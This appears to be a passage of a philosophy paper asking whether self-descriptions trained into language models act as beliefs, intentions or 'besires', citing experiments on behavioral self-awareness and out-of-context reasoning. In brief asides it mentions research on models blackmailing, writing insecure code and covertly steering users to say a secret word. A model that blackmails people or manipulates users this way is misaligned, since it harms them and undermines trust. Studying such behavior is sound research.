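Bratman has a related objection to Velleman, which he calls the problem of promiscuity. If a general tendency moves people to fulfill their expectations about themselves, it should move them just as strongly to trip over a step or mispronounce a word when they expect to. People mostly don't seem to work this way, but language models might. Researchers could test this by training one model on "I answer in German" and another on "I often misspell long words". If the models enacted both descriptions equally readily, Velleman's mechanism would fit them better than it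 fits people. But that would be a reason not to call the result an intention, since intending to do something is supposed to differ from expecting to blunder.

Rae Langton raises two worries about believing without evidence. The first is whether we can. Holton illustrates it with a box containing a card that has whatever color you believe it has. Most of us would find it hard to form any belief about the color. A language model doesn't face this obstacle, because its developer chooses the belief and trains it in. The second worry is whether we should. A belief should change to match the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world match it, so forming a belief in order to make it true, which Grice called "licensed wishful thinking", seems to reverse the belief's direction of fit.

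Marušić and Schwenkler answer with Velleman's distinction between accepting a claim in order to reflect the truth and accepting it in order to create the truth. Either way, one is committed to the claim being true. Antill similarly distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Whether a belief is correct must depend on the facts, but the facts may depend causally on the belief. Both answers seem right to me as far as they go for human agents, but Antill's is more useful for models because it lets a trained-in description be an ordinary belief even though it helps produce the behavior it describes.

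Another objection is that Velleman misdescribes how we know what we are about to do. On his account, the teacher's knowledge that she will speak German rests on evidence, including her expectation that she will. Critics say she knows it by having made up her mind, just as she knows what she is thinking without gathering evidence. Velleman can reply that evidence justifies her belief even though she didn't form it by consulting evidence. A language model that has written three German words can infer from them that it is answering in German, which is close to observation. Anscombe's kind of knowledge would require the model to know which language it will use before writing anything, without inferring this from its training documents or earlier replies.

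### Which versions contradict Hume

Velleman's cognitivism is consistent with the Humean view that beliefs motivate only in combination with desires, even though it gives a belief the role we would expect a motive to have. In his account, people's expectations about their own behavior move them only because they want to understand themselves. In a 2007 essay, he derived the will from two more general traits, curiosity and self-awareness. A curious creature wants to understand what goes on around it, and if it is also self-aware, it can recognize that its own behavior is part of what goes on. It will then want to understand its own behavior, and one way to do so is to act as it expects to. The desire to understand itself motivates it to do what it believes it will do.

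*Verdictive Organization of Desire* argues that widely accepted assumptions about desire and the explanation of action are enough to make self-conceptions partly self-fulfilling, even without Velleman's special motive. If so, finding that a self-description fulfills itself is no evidence against Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate.

Other versions differ in what they say moves the agent:

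| Version | What moves the agent | Conflict with Hume |
|---|---|---|
| Velleman's early view | A desire for self-knowledge, which the expectation directs | None |
| Velleman's later view | An aim of self-understanding that operates below the level of the person's own wants | None, if such an aim counts as a desire |
| Philip Clark | The intention, a desire-like state that requires a belief but doesn't contain one | None |
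| Marušić and Schwenkler | A belief reached by reasoning from the agent's ends | Yes, if the belief itself does the motivating |
| Harman's later view, and Setiya's | A belief with the power to motivate | Yes, unless a desire gives it that power |

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark agrees that anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it, but he denies that this belief is part of the intention. Accepting the link between intention and belief therefore doesn't commit anyone to the view that intentions are beliefs.

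Marušić and Schwenkler are harder to classify as Humean or anti-Humean. They describe practical reasoning as working out how to get something one desires, so the process usually starts with a desire, and a Humean can say that this desire motivates the agent throughout. But they identify the resulting intention with a belief, and they deny that belief is purely intellectual and dispassionate. They also allow that reasoning may determine which desires we act on. To contradict Hume outright, a cognitivist has to hold that an intention is nothing more than a belief, that this belief moves the agent, and that no standing desire or aim explains why it does.

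Clark's main objection to Marušić and Schwenkler shows why experiments on models would have trouble supporting that claim. A woman may sincerely conclude that she is going to end an affair, but not be moved to do it when the moment comes. Clark infers that she had the belief without the intention. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler replies that her belief was weak, because someone who strongly believes something is prepared to act on it when a lot is at stake.

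By Schwenkler's reasoning, the small models that could state the chatbots' descriptions but seldom acted on them believed those descriptions only weakly. This preserves the link between belief and intention, but it also makes readiness to act part of what strong belief is. No experiment could then find a strong belief about one's own conduct without the matching motivation. Nor would a model that acted on its description show that belief as Hume understood it, which does not move the believer until a desire is added, can motivate by itself.

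## The view that a self-description both reports and directs conduct

A model trained on "I answer in German" may have acquired a besire, a single state that both reports and directs what the model does. Humeans usually reply that besires are impossible.

### Direction of fit

Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may match word for word, but they are used differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he changes the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

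Michael Smith replaced the metaphor with a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) quotes his formulation, in which a belief that p tends to disappear when the believer perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about that p. For example, someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when she finds none, while someone who wants milk there goes to the shop.

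Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, sets out the Humean argument in four steps:

1. Cognitive states, such as beliefs, have the detective's direction of fit.
2. Motivational states have the shopper's.
3. No single state has both.
4. So no cognitive state is a motivational state.

People who believe in besires reject step 3. *A State of Besire* (2021) credits the word to J. E. J. Altham. Anti-Humeans have mostly used the idea to explain moral judgments, which look like beliefs about what is right and also seem to motivate people.

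### Signals that describe and direct

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with animal signals, such as the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call describes the situation, because it can bring chicks to food only if there is food where she is. Hens make the call because it has this effect, so it also directs the chicks. Millikan assumes that a chick comes when it hears the call, without first forming a belief about food and then using that belief and its desire to eat to work out what to do.

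In Millikan's theory, a signal's function is the effect of earlier signals of its type that explains why animals kept producing them. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its users into bringing about what it represents, and descriptive if it has to be true for its users to do their own jobs in the normal way. The hen's call is both. Millikan thinks states that are both directive and descriptive are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because a pure belief is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal by inference. On this account, a besire is a single state rather than a combination of a belief and a desire.

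Millikan suspects that human intentions also both describe and direct action. Someone who guides her action by representing what she is going to do can use the same representation to plan around it, so a second one would be redundant. Millikan says the same of social roles, which people often take on by grasping "what teachers do" without separating what teachers customarily do from what is demanded of them. Ordinary statements can also convey intentions. A university catalog's statement that professors will hold office hours during registration week informs the students and gives the professors an intention to hold them.

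### The case for a besire in a language model

Millikan's paper doesn't discuss language models, but the catalog example fits the documents developers write about them well. A sentence stating that an assistant admits when it is unsure gives an ordinary reader information about the assistant. For the model that will become that assistant, the sentence may both report and direct its conduct, as the catalog does for a professor.

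A model's self-description could also have both of Millikan's functions, descriptive and directive. Document training preserves whatever helps the model predict the documents, so the resulting state has a descriptive function. But developers presumably keep using such documents because models trained on them behave better. If the documents only taught models to recite a description, developers would replace them. The state would then also have a directive function, because it would exist in the finished assistant partly as a result of similar states guiding the conduct of earlier models.

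The best evidence that one state could both report and direct conduct comes from studying a network's internal activity. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examined Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, after training it to choose consistently between risky and safe options. The training had roughly the effect of adding one fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the network's internal activity. The researchers then trained only such a vector on the choices, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. With this vector added, the model made the choices it was trained to make and correctly described itself as risk-seeking or cautious. The words most strongly associated with a vector from a model trained to play safe included "cautious" and terms for reduction in several languages. If one small change to a network alters both the choices and the self-description, we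 may not need a separate belief and desire to explain them.

### Smith's objection and the replies to it

Suppose a model has the besire "I answer in German" and then finds five of its replies in English earlier in the conversation. The state should weaken as a belief, but as a desire it should persist and make the next reply German. Smith calls such a state "plain incoherent" because the same perception would tend both to remove it and to leave it in place.

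Bromwich agrees that one state can't have both tendencies toward the same content, but argues that the contents can differ. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. The hen's call also has two contents, roughly "there is food here" and "come and eat". A model's self-description might likewise combine a general claim that it answers in German with a directive about the reply it is about to write. Its past replies in English are evidence against the general claim, but they can't show that the directive has failed, because the model hasn't written the new reply yet.

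This answers the charge of incoherence, but the rest of Bromwich's account fits self-descriptions badly. Bromwich holds that every belief can motivate because every belief disposes the believer to act as if it were true. But a belief doesn't dispose the believer to make it true. A man who believes he is clumsy lets someone else carry the vase, but his belief doesn't dispose him to drop it. Similarly, a model that treated the description "I answer in German" as true might warn a user who reads only English, but that wouldn't explain why it answers in German.

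*A State of Besire* uses the example of hope to defend besires that have a single content. A novelist who has sold 20 copies of a self-published book can keep hoping to win the Nobel Prize despite strong evidence that she won't, just as she could keep desiring it. When the committee announces another winner, the hope tends to vanish, as a belief would. So a state can persist despite strong evidence and still end when the evidence is conclusive. Similarly, a model might still describe itself as replying in German after giving five English replies, but stop after five hundred. A stubborn belief would show the same pattern, so the pattern suggests a besire only if the self-description also makes German replies more likely while it lasts.

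Law objects to Smith's definitions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, but someone who has measured them still believes they are equal. Some desires fade when people learn that they won't get what they want. Law concludes that beliefs and desires differ in the norms that apply to them, and that one state can be subject to both sets of norms. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, you have evidence against the belief and a practical reason to keep it. A developer might similarly have reason to correct an assistant's self-description as a report and to keep it as a standard. I think Law's reply shows that besires are possible, but it gives no reason to think that a language model has one.

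### Training and use

One can also reply that in language models the two directions of fit operate at different times, though this is harder to argue about people. During training, the software adjusts the parameters to fit the documents, which changes the description. During use, the parameters are fixed, and the description makes German replies more likely. Smith's conflict requires both tendencies at once, so it never arises.

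This condition is too easy to meet, because everything a model learns has the same two phases. A model learns from text that Paris is the capital of France, and that knowledge then shapes what it writes about France, but nobody would call it a besire.

The training documents also aren't a record of the model's conduct. A model that always answers in English will still learn "I answer in German" if enough documents include it, because it learns the description without checking it against its own behavior. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, but developers reward good replies rather than accurate self-descriptions.

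The two phases are also not fully separate. A model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but its internal activity responds to everything in the prompt, including its own earlier replies. Smith can therefore still ask how the five English replies affect the model's state when it begins the sixth.

### Which gives way when conduct and description conflict

When the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective recording the purchases changes the list. Researchers could test which of these a model does. They could train a new behavior without mentioning it and see whether the model's self-description changes, then train a new self-description without demonstrating it and see whether the behavior changes.

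| If the description | after training on new conduct | after training on a new description |
|---|---|---|
| only reports | the description changes to match | the conduct stays the same |
| only directs | the description stays the same | the conduct changes to match |
| does both | the description changes to match | the conduct changes to match |

Both halves of the test have to use the same model and the same behavior. Passing both would not prove that the model has a besire, because one mechanism might make the description reflect the conduct while a separate one makes the conduct follow the description. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the state in the network, remove it, and see whether the description and the conduct both change.

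Agreement between a model's self-description and its conduct doesn't show whether the description reports the conduct or directs it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes a score for whether the trait a model declares matches its later behavior. A model that claims to be cautious but takes risks could improve its score either by taking fewer risks or by admitting that it takes them. The score is a good measure of honesty, but it has no direction of fit, because it doesn't specify whether the description or the conduct should change to match the other.

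### Models that describe behavior they were only shown

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, ran the half of the test that starts from conduct. They used GPT-4o to write 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a riskier and a safer option, such as a 50% chance of $100 or a guaranteed $50. They trained one copy of GPT-4o always to take the risky option and another always to take the safe one, and did the same with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The questions avoided words such as "risk", so the training data demonstrated a policy without describing it, the reverse of the Pangolin experiment.

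Betley and colleagues then asked the models about themselves, without examples in the prompt or any written reasoning. When asked for one word to describe its behavior toward risk, the risk-trained GPT-4o answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23%, "reckless" 20%, and "risky" or "daring" the rest. The copy trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without either training most often said "balanced" (34%) or "cautious" (29%). The pattern held across seven kinds of question and five training runs, and also appeared in Llama.

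In one indirect question, the prompt stated that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, and then asked what photosynthesis is. A model had to apply what it had learned about itself to choose the right language, so it couldn't succeed just by producing words associated with gambling.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on whole conversations in which it gets the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself. They then tested whether the model could identify the word and its own goal. Getting someone to say a word is closer to a purpose than a liking for gambles is, and the experiment suggests that models can report more than simple preferences.

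These results rule out the second row of the table, at least for attitudes to risk. Before training, GPT-4o described itself as balanced or cautious. If that description had only directed its conduct, it should have stayed the same while the model learned to gamble. But the description changed along with the model's choices, even though the training data contained no self-descriptions.

But the results don't distinguish the first row from the third, because a description that only reported the model's choices would have changed in the same way. Betley and colleagues didn't train a model to call itself bold and then test how it gambled. The photosynthesis question comes closest to testing the route from description to conduct, since the model's view of itself affects its choice of language. But the prompt supplies the rule that connects the two, so a plain belief combined with a desire to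 follow the prompt would produce the same answer.

Studies that train models on documents have found conduct following a description, but mostly in other models and for other behaviors. Meinke and Evans gave one model conflicting descriptions and demonstrations, and it mostly followed the demonstrations. They measured only what the model did, so we don't know what it would have said about itself.

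### One state, or one cause with two effects

The self-reports may also come from something less specific than a self-description, such as a tendency to make risk more prominent in everything the model writes about people. After training a model to take risks, Betley and colleagues asked it, "How risk-seeking is my friend Lucy?" It rated her as more risk-seeking too, though the effect was weaker than for the model itself. The researchers then added questions to the training data about what six other people would choose, with the answers an ordinary GPT-4o would give. This almost completely removed the effect on other people, even those who weren't in the training data, but the model still described itself as risk-seeking.

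This complicates the evidence from vectors, because a single vector that changes both a model's choices and its self-reports could be a common cause of both rather than a besire. Strong coffee can make a man's hands shake and make him say he is jittery, but the coffee doesn't describe anything. The vector would be part of a besire only if the network used it to represent what the model is like and used that same representation in choosing.

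Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that single vectors also work for models trained to write insecure code and to play the secret-word game. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced accurate self-descriptions only about 10% to 22% of the time. So the training seems to add something separate for each behavior rather than a general ability to observe oneself. We would expect this of besires, but also of common causes. The scores measured only the models' self-descriptions, so they don't show whether each vector also controlled the matching conduct.

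Smith has another argument against besires, which experiments on models can address more directly. If a single state is both a belief and a desire, no one should be able to lose the desire and keep the belief. Yet depressed people, Smith says, can keep their view of what is right and lose all motivation to act on it. Bromwich answers that clinical studies find that depression affects thinking as well as motivation, so Smith can't assume that their judgment is unaffected.

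Researchers can measure a language model's conduct and its self-reports separately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character had hidden preferences about five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The model saw only which option each character preferred. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to imagine being the character and report how heavily it weighed each feature.

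After 1,000 training steps, the preferences the researchers inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with its true preferences, but at only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had never trained the model on reports. For a long stretch of training, the model acted on preferences it could not accurately describe. Conversely, Berglund's small models could state a chatbot's description without acting on it, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits poorly predicted their behavior.

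These gaps count against the idea that a model's self-descriptions are always besires, but a model might acquire a besire later in training. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in whether they reported accurately. The two tasks drew on more similar parts of the weights in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on the same layer of the network, while in the inaccurate models choosing relied most on a layer 11 places later. The ranges for the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify an individual model.

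This is better evidence for a shared state than a vector that happens to have two effects. Still, a model would also use an ordinary desire in both choosing and reporting if it could introspect on that desire accurately. The model was trained only on choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether its reports help guide them. To test that, researchers could use the same setup to train a model only to report that Gregor Samsa cares about noise, and then see whether it starts choosing quieter washing machines for him.

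### Telling a model what it is like, or what someone wants it to be

The wording of a description might also affect whether it directs conduct. In their study of whether documents about Claude's constitution reduce blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues tried several framings. Some documents stated that Anthropic wants Claude to be a certain way, some that Claude tends to be that way, and some that Claude prefers to act that way. Psychologists have compared similar wordings by telling some children that they are tidy and others that they should be.

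The three framings differ in whose desire, if anyone's, they mention. "Anthropic wants Claude to be honest" reports someone else's desire, so a Humean would expect it to motivate the model only if the model wants to do what Anthropic wants. "Claude has a preference for honesty" attributes a desire to Claude, but a model could learn that as a fact about Claude without acquiring the preference. "Claude tends to be honest" describes behavior without mentioning anyone's desires. If models act on this third wording alone, that would support the besire reading more than acting on either of the others would.

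The published comparison is mainly between documents and chat data, and it doesn't show which framing works best. For each document, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write a user question that the document, lightly rephrased, would answer. For each set of documents, they then trained separate models on the documents and on the resulting conversations. Whatever the framing, the models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination. They were only slightly ahead on open-ended questions, which the researchers regard as closer to a test of behavior. All of these tests concerned the constitution, not what the model does when it can cause harm.

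A direct comparison would keep the content and number of documents the same, change only the framing, and measure conduct separately from self-report. If "Claude tends to be honest" changed conduct as much as "Anthropic wants Claude to be honest", the text could affect what the model does without mentioning anyone's wishes. The model might then have a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, or it might just be predicting what Claude would write.

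## The view that next-token prediction supplies the missing desire

A Humean can explain why a model trained on sentences about Pangolin answers in German without positing a new kind of mental state. In pretraining, every language model learns to continue text the way such text usually continues. If this amounts to a standing desire, the documents about Pangolin only have to change the model's beliefs about how Pangolin is likely to reply. The existing desire and the new belief would together produce the German answers, so premise (3) of the argument against Hume, that no desire already present in the model accounts for the change, would be false.

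The philosophers discussed below write about language models in general or about human motivation, so applying their views to training on descriptions of AI behavior goes beyond what they claim.

### What pretraining minimizes

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ ln p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T

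Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token after processing the ones before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, because ln 1 = 0, while a token at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 1% adds 4.6. So when the model trains on "Pangolin replies in German", raising the probability of "German" from 1% to 50% reduces the sum by about 3.9.

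On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If a fifth of the documents that begin in a certain way continue in German and the rest in English, the best probability for German is 20%. A person who wanted to guess right and thought German had a 20% chance would guess English every time. But a language model's network outputs probabilities, and a separate sampling program usually picks a token at random in proportion to them, so the reply starts in German about one time in five. If the developer sets the sampler to take the most probable token every time, the reply always starts in English.

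So the Humean should describe the desire as something like wanting to write the sort of text that would follow, with all its variety, rather than wanting to guess right. A setting outside the network helps carry out that desire.

### Pangolin as a case of belief and desire

With that adjustment, the explanation goes as follows:

1. Since pretraining, the model has wanted to continue text as it would be likely to continue.
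2. It expects English questions to get English answers, and has no special expectation about Pangolin.
3. The documents lead it to believe that Pangolin replies in German.
4. A prompt presents a question in English and ends with "Pangolin:".
5. The model concludes that German is likely to come next.
6. Wanting to write what is likely, it writes German.

A desire to predict the next token can explain what the base models do in the Pangolin experiment, even if they see nothing good about German. It can explain the weather reports in the same way. Velleman's desire for self-understanding plays a similar role, because it is also general and beliefs determine what it leads someone to do, but a desire to predict text need not be about oneself.

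Step 5 is easy to overlook. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if these models have implicit intentions, they intend to predict the hidden token, and that if they have implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens in the training data. The claim about intentions fits the Humean view, but the claim about beliefs makes the Pangolin result hard to explain. In the descriptions, Pangolin's name is correlated with the English word "German", not with German words such as "heute" or "Wetter". A model that had learned only this correlation would complete the sentence about Pangolin correctly but keep answering in English. To answer in German, it has to make some use of what "replies in German" means.

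Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that representing the world can be a means of predicting the next word, as when some grasp of physics helps with predicting a physics textbook. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers used probes on the network's internal activity to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network played just as well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training data. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention later work suggesting that it relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles, so its grasp of the game may be messier than the probe results suggest. Still, something in the network keeps track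 of the board, which is decent evidence for the belief half of the Humean explanation.

### Selection, representation and tendency

The claim about desire is much harder to support, partly because "the model predicts text" can describe what training selected, what the network represents, or what it tends to do.

Pretraining plainly selects for accurate next-token prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, since parameter settings that reduce prediction error tend to persist, and they think that either process gives a clear sense of a goal. But the products of a selection process may not want what it selects for. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, largely by giving them appetites for food, sex and company, not a wish to have as many descendants as possible. Selection for low prediction error might similarly have produced a network that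 wants something else, or nothing.

Nobody computes a loss once the model is in use, because the model is writing the text itself and there is no actual next token to compare with its output. If it answers as Pangolin in English, that isn't counted as a mistake, which rules out the idea that the model writes German in order to lower its loss. Training may still have left the model with a desire, in the way that someone whose parents praised her for tidying up may still like a tidy room decades later.

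What the network represents is an empirical question, and the Othello probes don't settle it for desires. They detected the state of the board, but nothing that marked a likely move as something to bring about. There may be no such representation. The network's last step turns its internal activity into probabilities whatever the text is about, so it can produce likely text without representing likelihood as a goal.

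A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can say that a desire is just a tendency to act in certain ways, and the network has such tendencies. On the definition from Robert Stalnaker that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition doesn't require a feeling or an inner sentence. Base models have a very stable disposition of roughly this sort. When given half a recipe, half a court judgment or half a line of code, they continue with the same kind of text.

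### One desire, or none

The published view closest to the Humean one is in Frankish's *What are large language models doing?* (2024). Frankish distinguishes deep theories, on which beliefs and desires are internal states that a system uses in reasoning, from shallow theories, on which they are dispositions of the whole system, like character traits. He adopts a shallow theory, partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He then asked ChatGPT a series of questions about Balzac's wedding, which the model placed in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. We could have predicted roughly what it would answer only by supposing that it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and on a shallow theory that is enough for it to have the belief.

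Beliefs alone don't explain why the model answered, and Frankish, like Hume, looks for a desire. He doesn't think the model wants to inform anyone. People want to communicate because they are social creatures with needs they can't meet alone, but a language model has no needs. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we predict by treating it as wanting to play chess, though it gets neither pleasure nor company from the game. He proposes that the language model wants to play "the chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because they have many beliefs but only one goal.

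Frankish doesn't rule out treating next-word prediction as ChatGPT's goal instead, but he thinks this would be far less useful. To forecast the Balzac answers that way, we would have to credit ChatGPT with detailed beliefs about which words follow which, and we would learn little more than we do by regarding it as a machine built to predict text.

The point about Balzac is fair, but the German replies fit the chat game less well. A cooperative reply to a question in English is normally in English. Frankish allows special instructions to change the rules for one session, but those instructions are part of the input, which didn't include Pangolin's description. If we instead attribute to the model a desire to predict text, we need to add only one specific belief, that Pangolin replies in German, to get a usable forecast. The chat game may better describe a finished assistant, but prediction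 better fits the base models in the early experiments.

A desire shared by every language model can't explain how they differ, but Humeans use beliefs to explain those differences. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Next-token prediction doesn't explain why the first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but can't give good advice on whisking eggs. This doesn't count against the Humean view, because two people who both want to give correct answers will also differ in what they can tell you if they know different things.

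A more troubling problem for this view is that explaining what a model does often seems to require a more specific desire than predicting the next token. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that combine a language model with a stored record of what has happened to them. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The paper argues that without this goal, little would unify the agent's many conversations during the day or explain why a party gradually took shape. A defender of the prediction view could reply that the model was only writing what someone planning a party would do. That may be true, but the goal of planning a party is still a better guide to what the agent would do next than the goal of predicting text.

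### Doubts about whether models want anything

Murray Shanahan would reject the third step of the Humean explanation. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he is willing to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model, which is the function that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. But he thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. If he is right, the bare model has no belief for a desire to combine with, so the case is not evidence for or against Hume's view. Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), however, explicitly allows that a system built on a language model could in principle warrant description in terms of beliefs and intentions.

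Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about representations, but they leave open whether language models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They cite coding agents as evidence for these dispositions, because the agents break a goal into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But the agents' goals come from the user's prompt, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and pretraining, later training and the prompt all influence the agents' behavior without any clear order of priority.

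They treat instability as the most serious threat. A small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Either each session creates a separate agent with its own desires, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the changes. A desire to continue text plausibly is another candidate for that stable goal, and arguably a better one, because small changes in wording change what text is likely to follow. A question full of spelling mistakes tends to appear alongside different text than a polished one does, so a predictor should respond to it differently.

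Researchers also disagree about whether to look for beliefs and desires inside the network or in its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to become easier for those who think beliefs and desires are internal representations, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to map internal features onto beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behavior. But inferring desires from behavior is also difficult. We usually work out what someone wants by holding her beliefs fixed, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs. It also notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a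 role. A German reply could therefore reflect a changed belief about Pangolin or a wish to play along, and we couldn't tell which from the reply alone.

### Nagel's objection

Even if the functionalist is right that a disposition is enough for a desire, such a disposition may be too easy to find. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel grants that whenever someone intentionally pursues a goal, we can truly say that she desires it. If the thought of her future happiness moves a woman to save money, then she wants to be happy in the future. But we can say this just because the thought moved her. It would be true whatever the causes were, so it gives us no reason to think that a desire was among them. The thought may have moved her by itself.

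The same objection applies to the model. It learned that Pangolin replies in German, and when prompted as Pangolin, it wrote German. If our only reason for adding that it must have wanted to write likely text is that it did write likely text, we have redescribed the result without explaining it. An anti-Humean could accept that the model had a desire in this sense and still hold that the belief alone motivated it to write German.

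Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks this argument has had far more influence than it deserves. If John is a son, it follows that he has had parents, but nobody concludes that his parents had no part in producing him. In the same way, a desire could follow from the description of an act and still be a cause of it. That seems right, so Nagel's argument can't show that the desire plays no part in causing the act. But Pigden's reply doesn't show that any particular desire is real, and whether the model's desire is real is the point at issue.

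Pigden's own account of desire is more useful here. He proposes that a desire for an outcome is the ground of a complex disposition to do one thing if it seems to lead to the outcome, to do another if that seems to lead there instead, and to want obstacles out of the way. For example, someone who wants to whistle while she works will get rid of her chewing gum. Pigden accepts that an agent could conceivably act on a belief about means without any such disposition, though he thinks this would be psychologically weird. A language model might well be such an agent, so we need to ask what else a desire to predict would lead a model to do.

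### What a desire to predict would lead us to expect

If a model's only desire is to predict the next token, it should act out unflattering descriptions as readily as flattering ones. Bratman thought Velleman's theory implied the same about people. A model that wanted to be helpful, or to think well of itself, should instead resist "Pangolin often misspells long words" and welcome "Pangolin is scrupulously honest".

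A fair test would have to account for the model's prior odds of each behavior, since its training data probably contains many more examples of AI systems that spell correctly than of ones that don't. Researchers could compare how much equally numerous and varied documents shift the odds of each behavior, rather than how often each behavior occurs. The early evidence doesn't settle much. The largest GPT-3 failed to enact the description of Albatross, the chatbot that answers incorrectly, but it also failed to enact Pangolin's, so we can't attribute the failure to a dislike of being wrong.

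Other predictions concern the surrounding text. If the prompt is headed "Transcript from the day Pangolin's language settings failed", a predictor should write English, since the transcript would probably be in English. A model that had only acquired a desire to write German would have no reason to switch. If two sources disagree about Pangolin, a predictor should act on the more reliable one. Berglund and colleagues found that models came to favor the more reliable source when recalling descriptions, but this doesn't show whether they would also act on it.

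The Humean also has to avoid circular reasoning. If our only evidence of what a model thinks is likely is what it writes, then anything it writes will confirm that it wanted to write likely text. We need separate evidence of the belief, and the model's answers to questions about Pangolin provide it. But this evidence creates a problem for the Humean, because the small models could state the descriptions but seldom acted on them. If they believed that Pangolin replies in German and wanted to write likely text, they should have written German. The Humean's best reply is probably that these models never reached step 5. They also had trouble with instructions in the prompt, so they may have had the belief and the desire but been unable to combine them.

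Base models do poorly on Pigden's other mark of desire, the readiness to use different means and clear away obstacles. An agent that wanted to predict how a half-quoted document continues would look up the rest if it had a search tool. It might also steer a conversation toward text that is easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't directly reward either behavior, because it scores the model only on existing documents, which the model's outputs can't affect. It produces something that works on almost any text but can act only by outputting probabilities for the next token. This is more than Nagel's mere shadow of a desire, since it yields predictions that could turn out false, but it is much less than what we normally mean by wanting something.

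### After reinforcement learning

For finished assistants the explanation gets more complicated, because reinforcement learning rewards replies for being helpful, correct or harmless, whether or not they are likely. In a common version, developers maximize the average reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If the training fully succeeds, the result is

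π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where p(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x before this stage, π(y | x) is the probability afterward, r(x, y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) Say that a model gives German replies a 20% chance, that English replies earn one more point, and that β is 0.5. The odds of German then fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which leaves German at roughly 3%.

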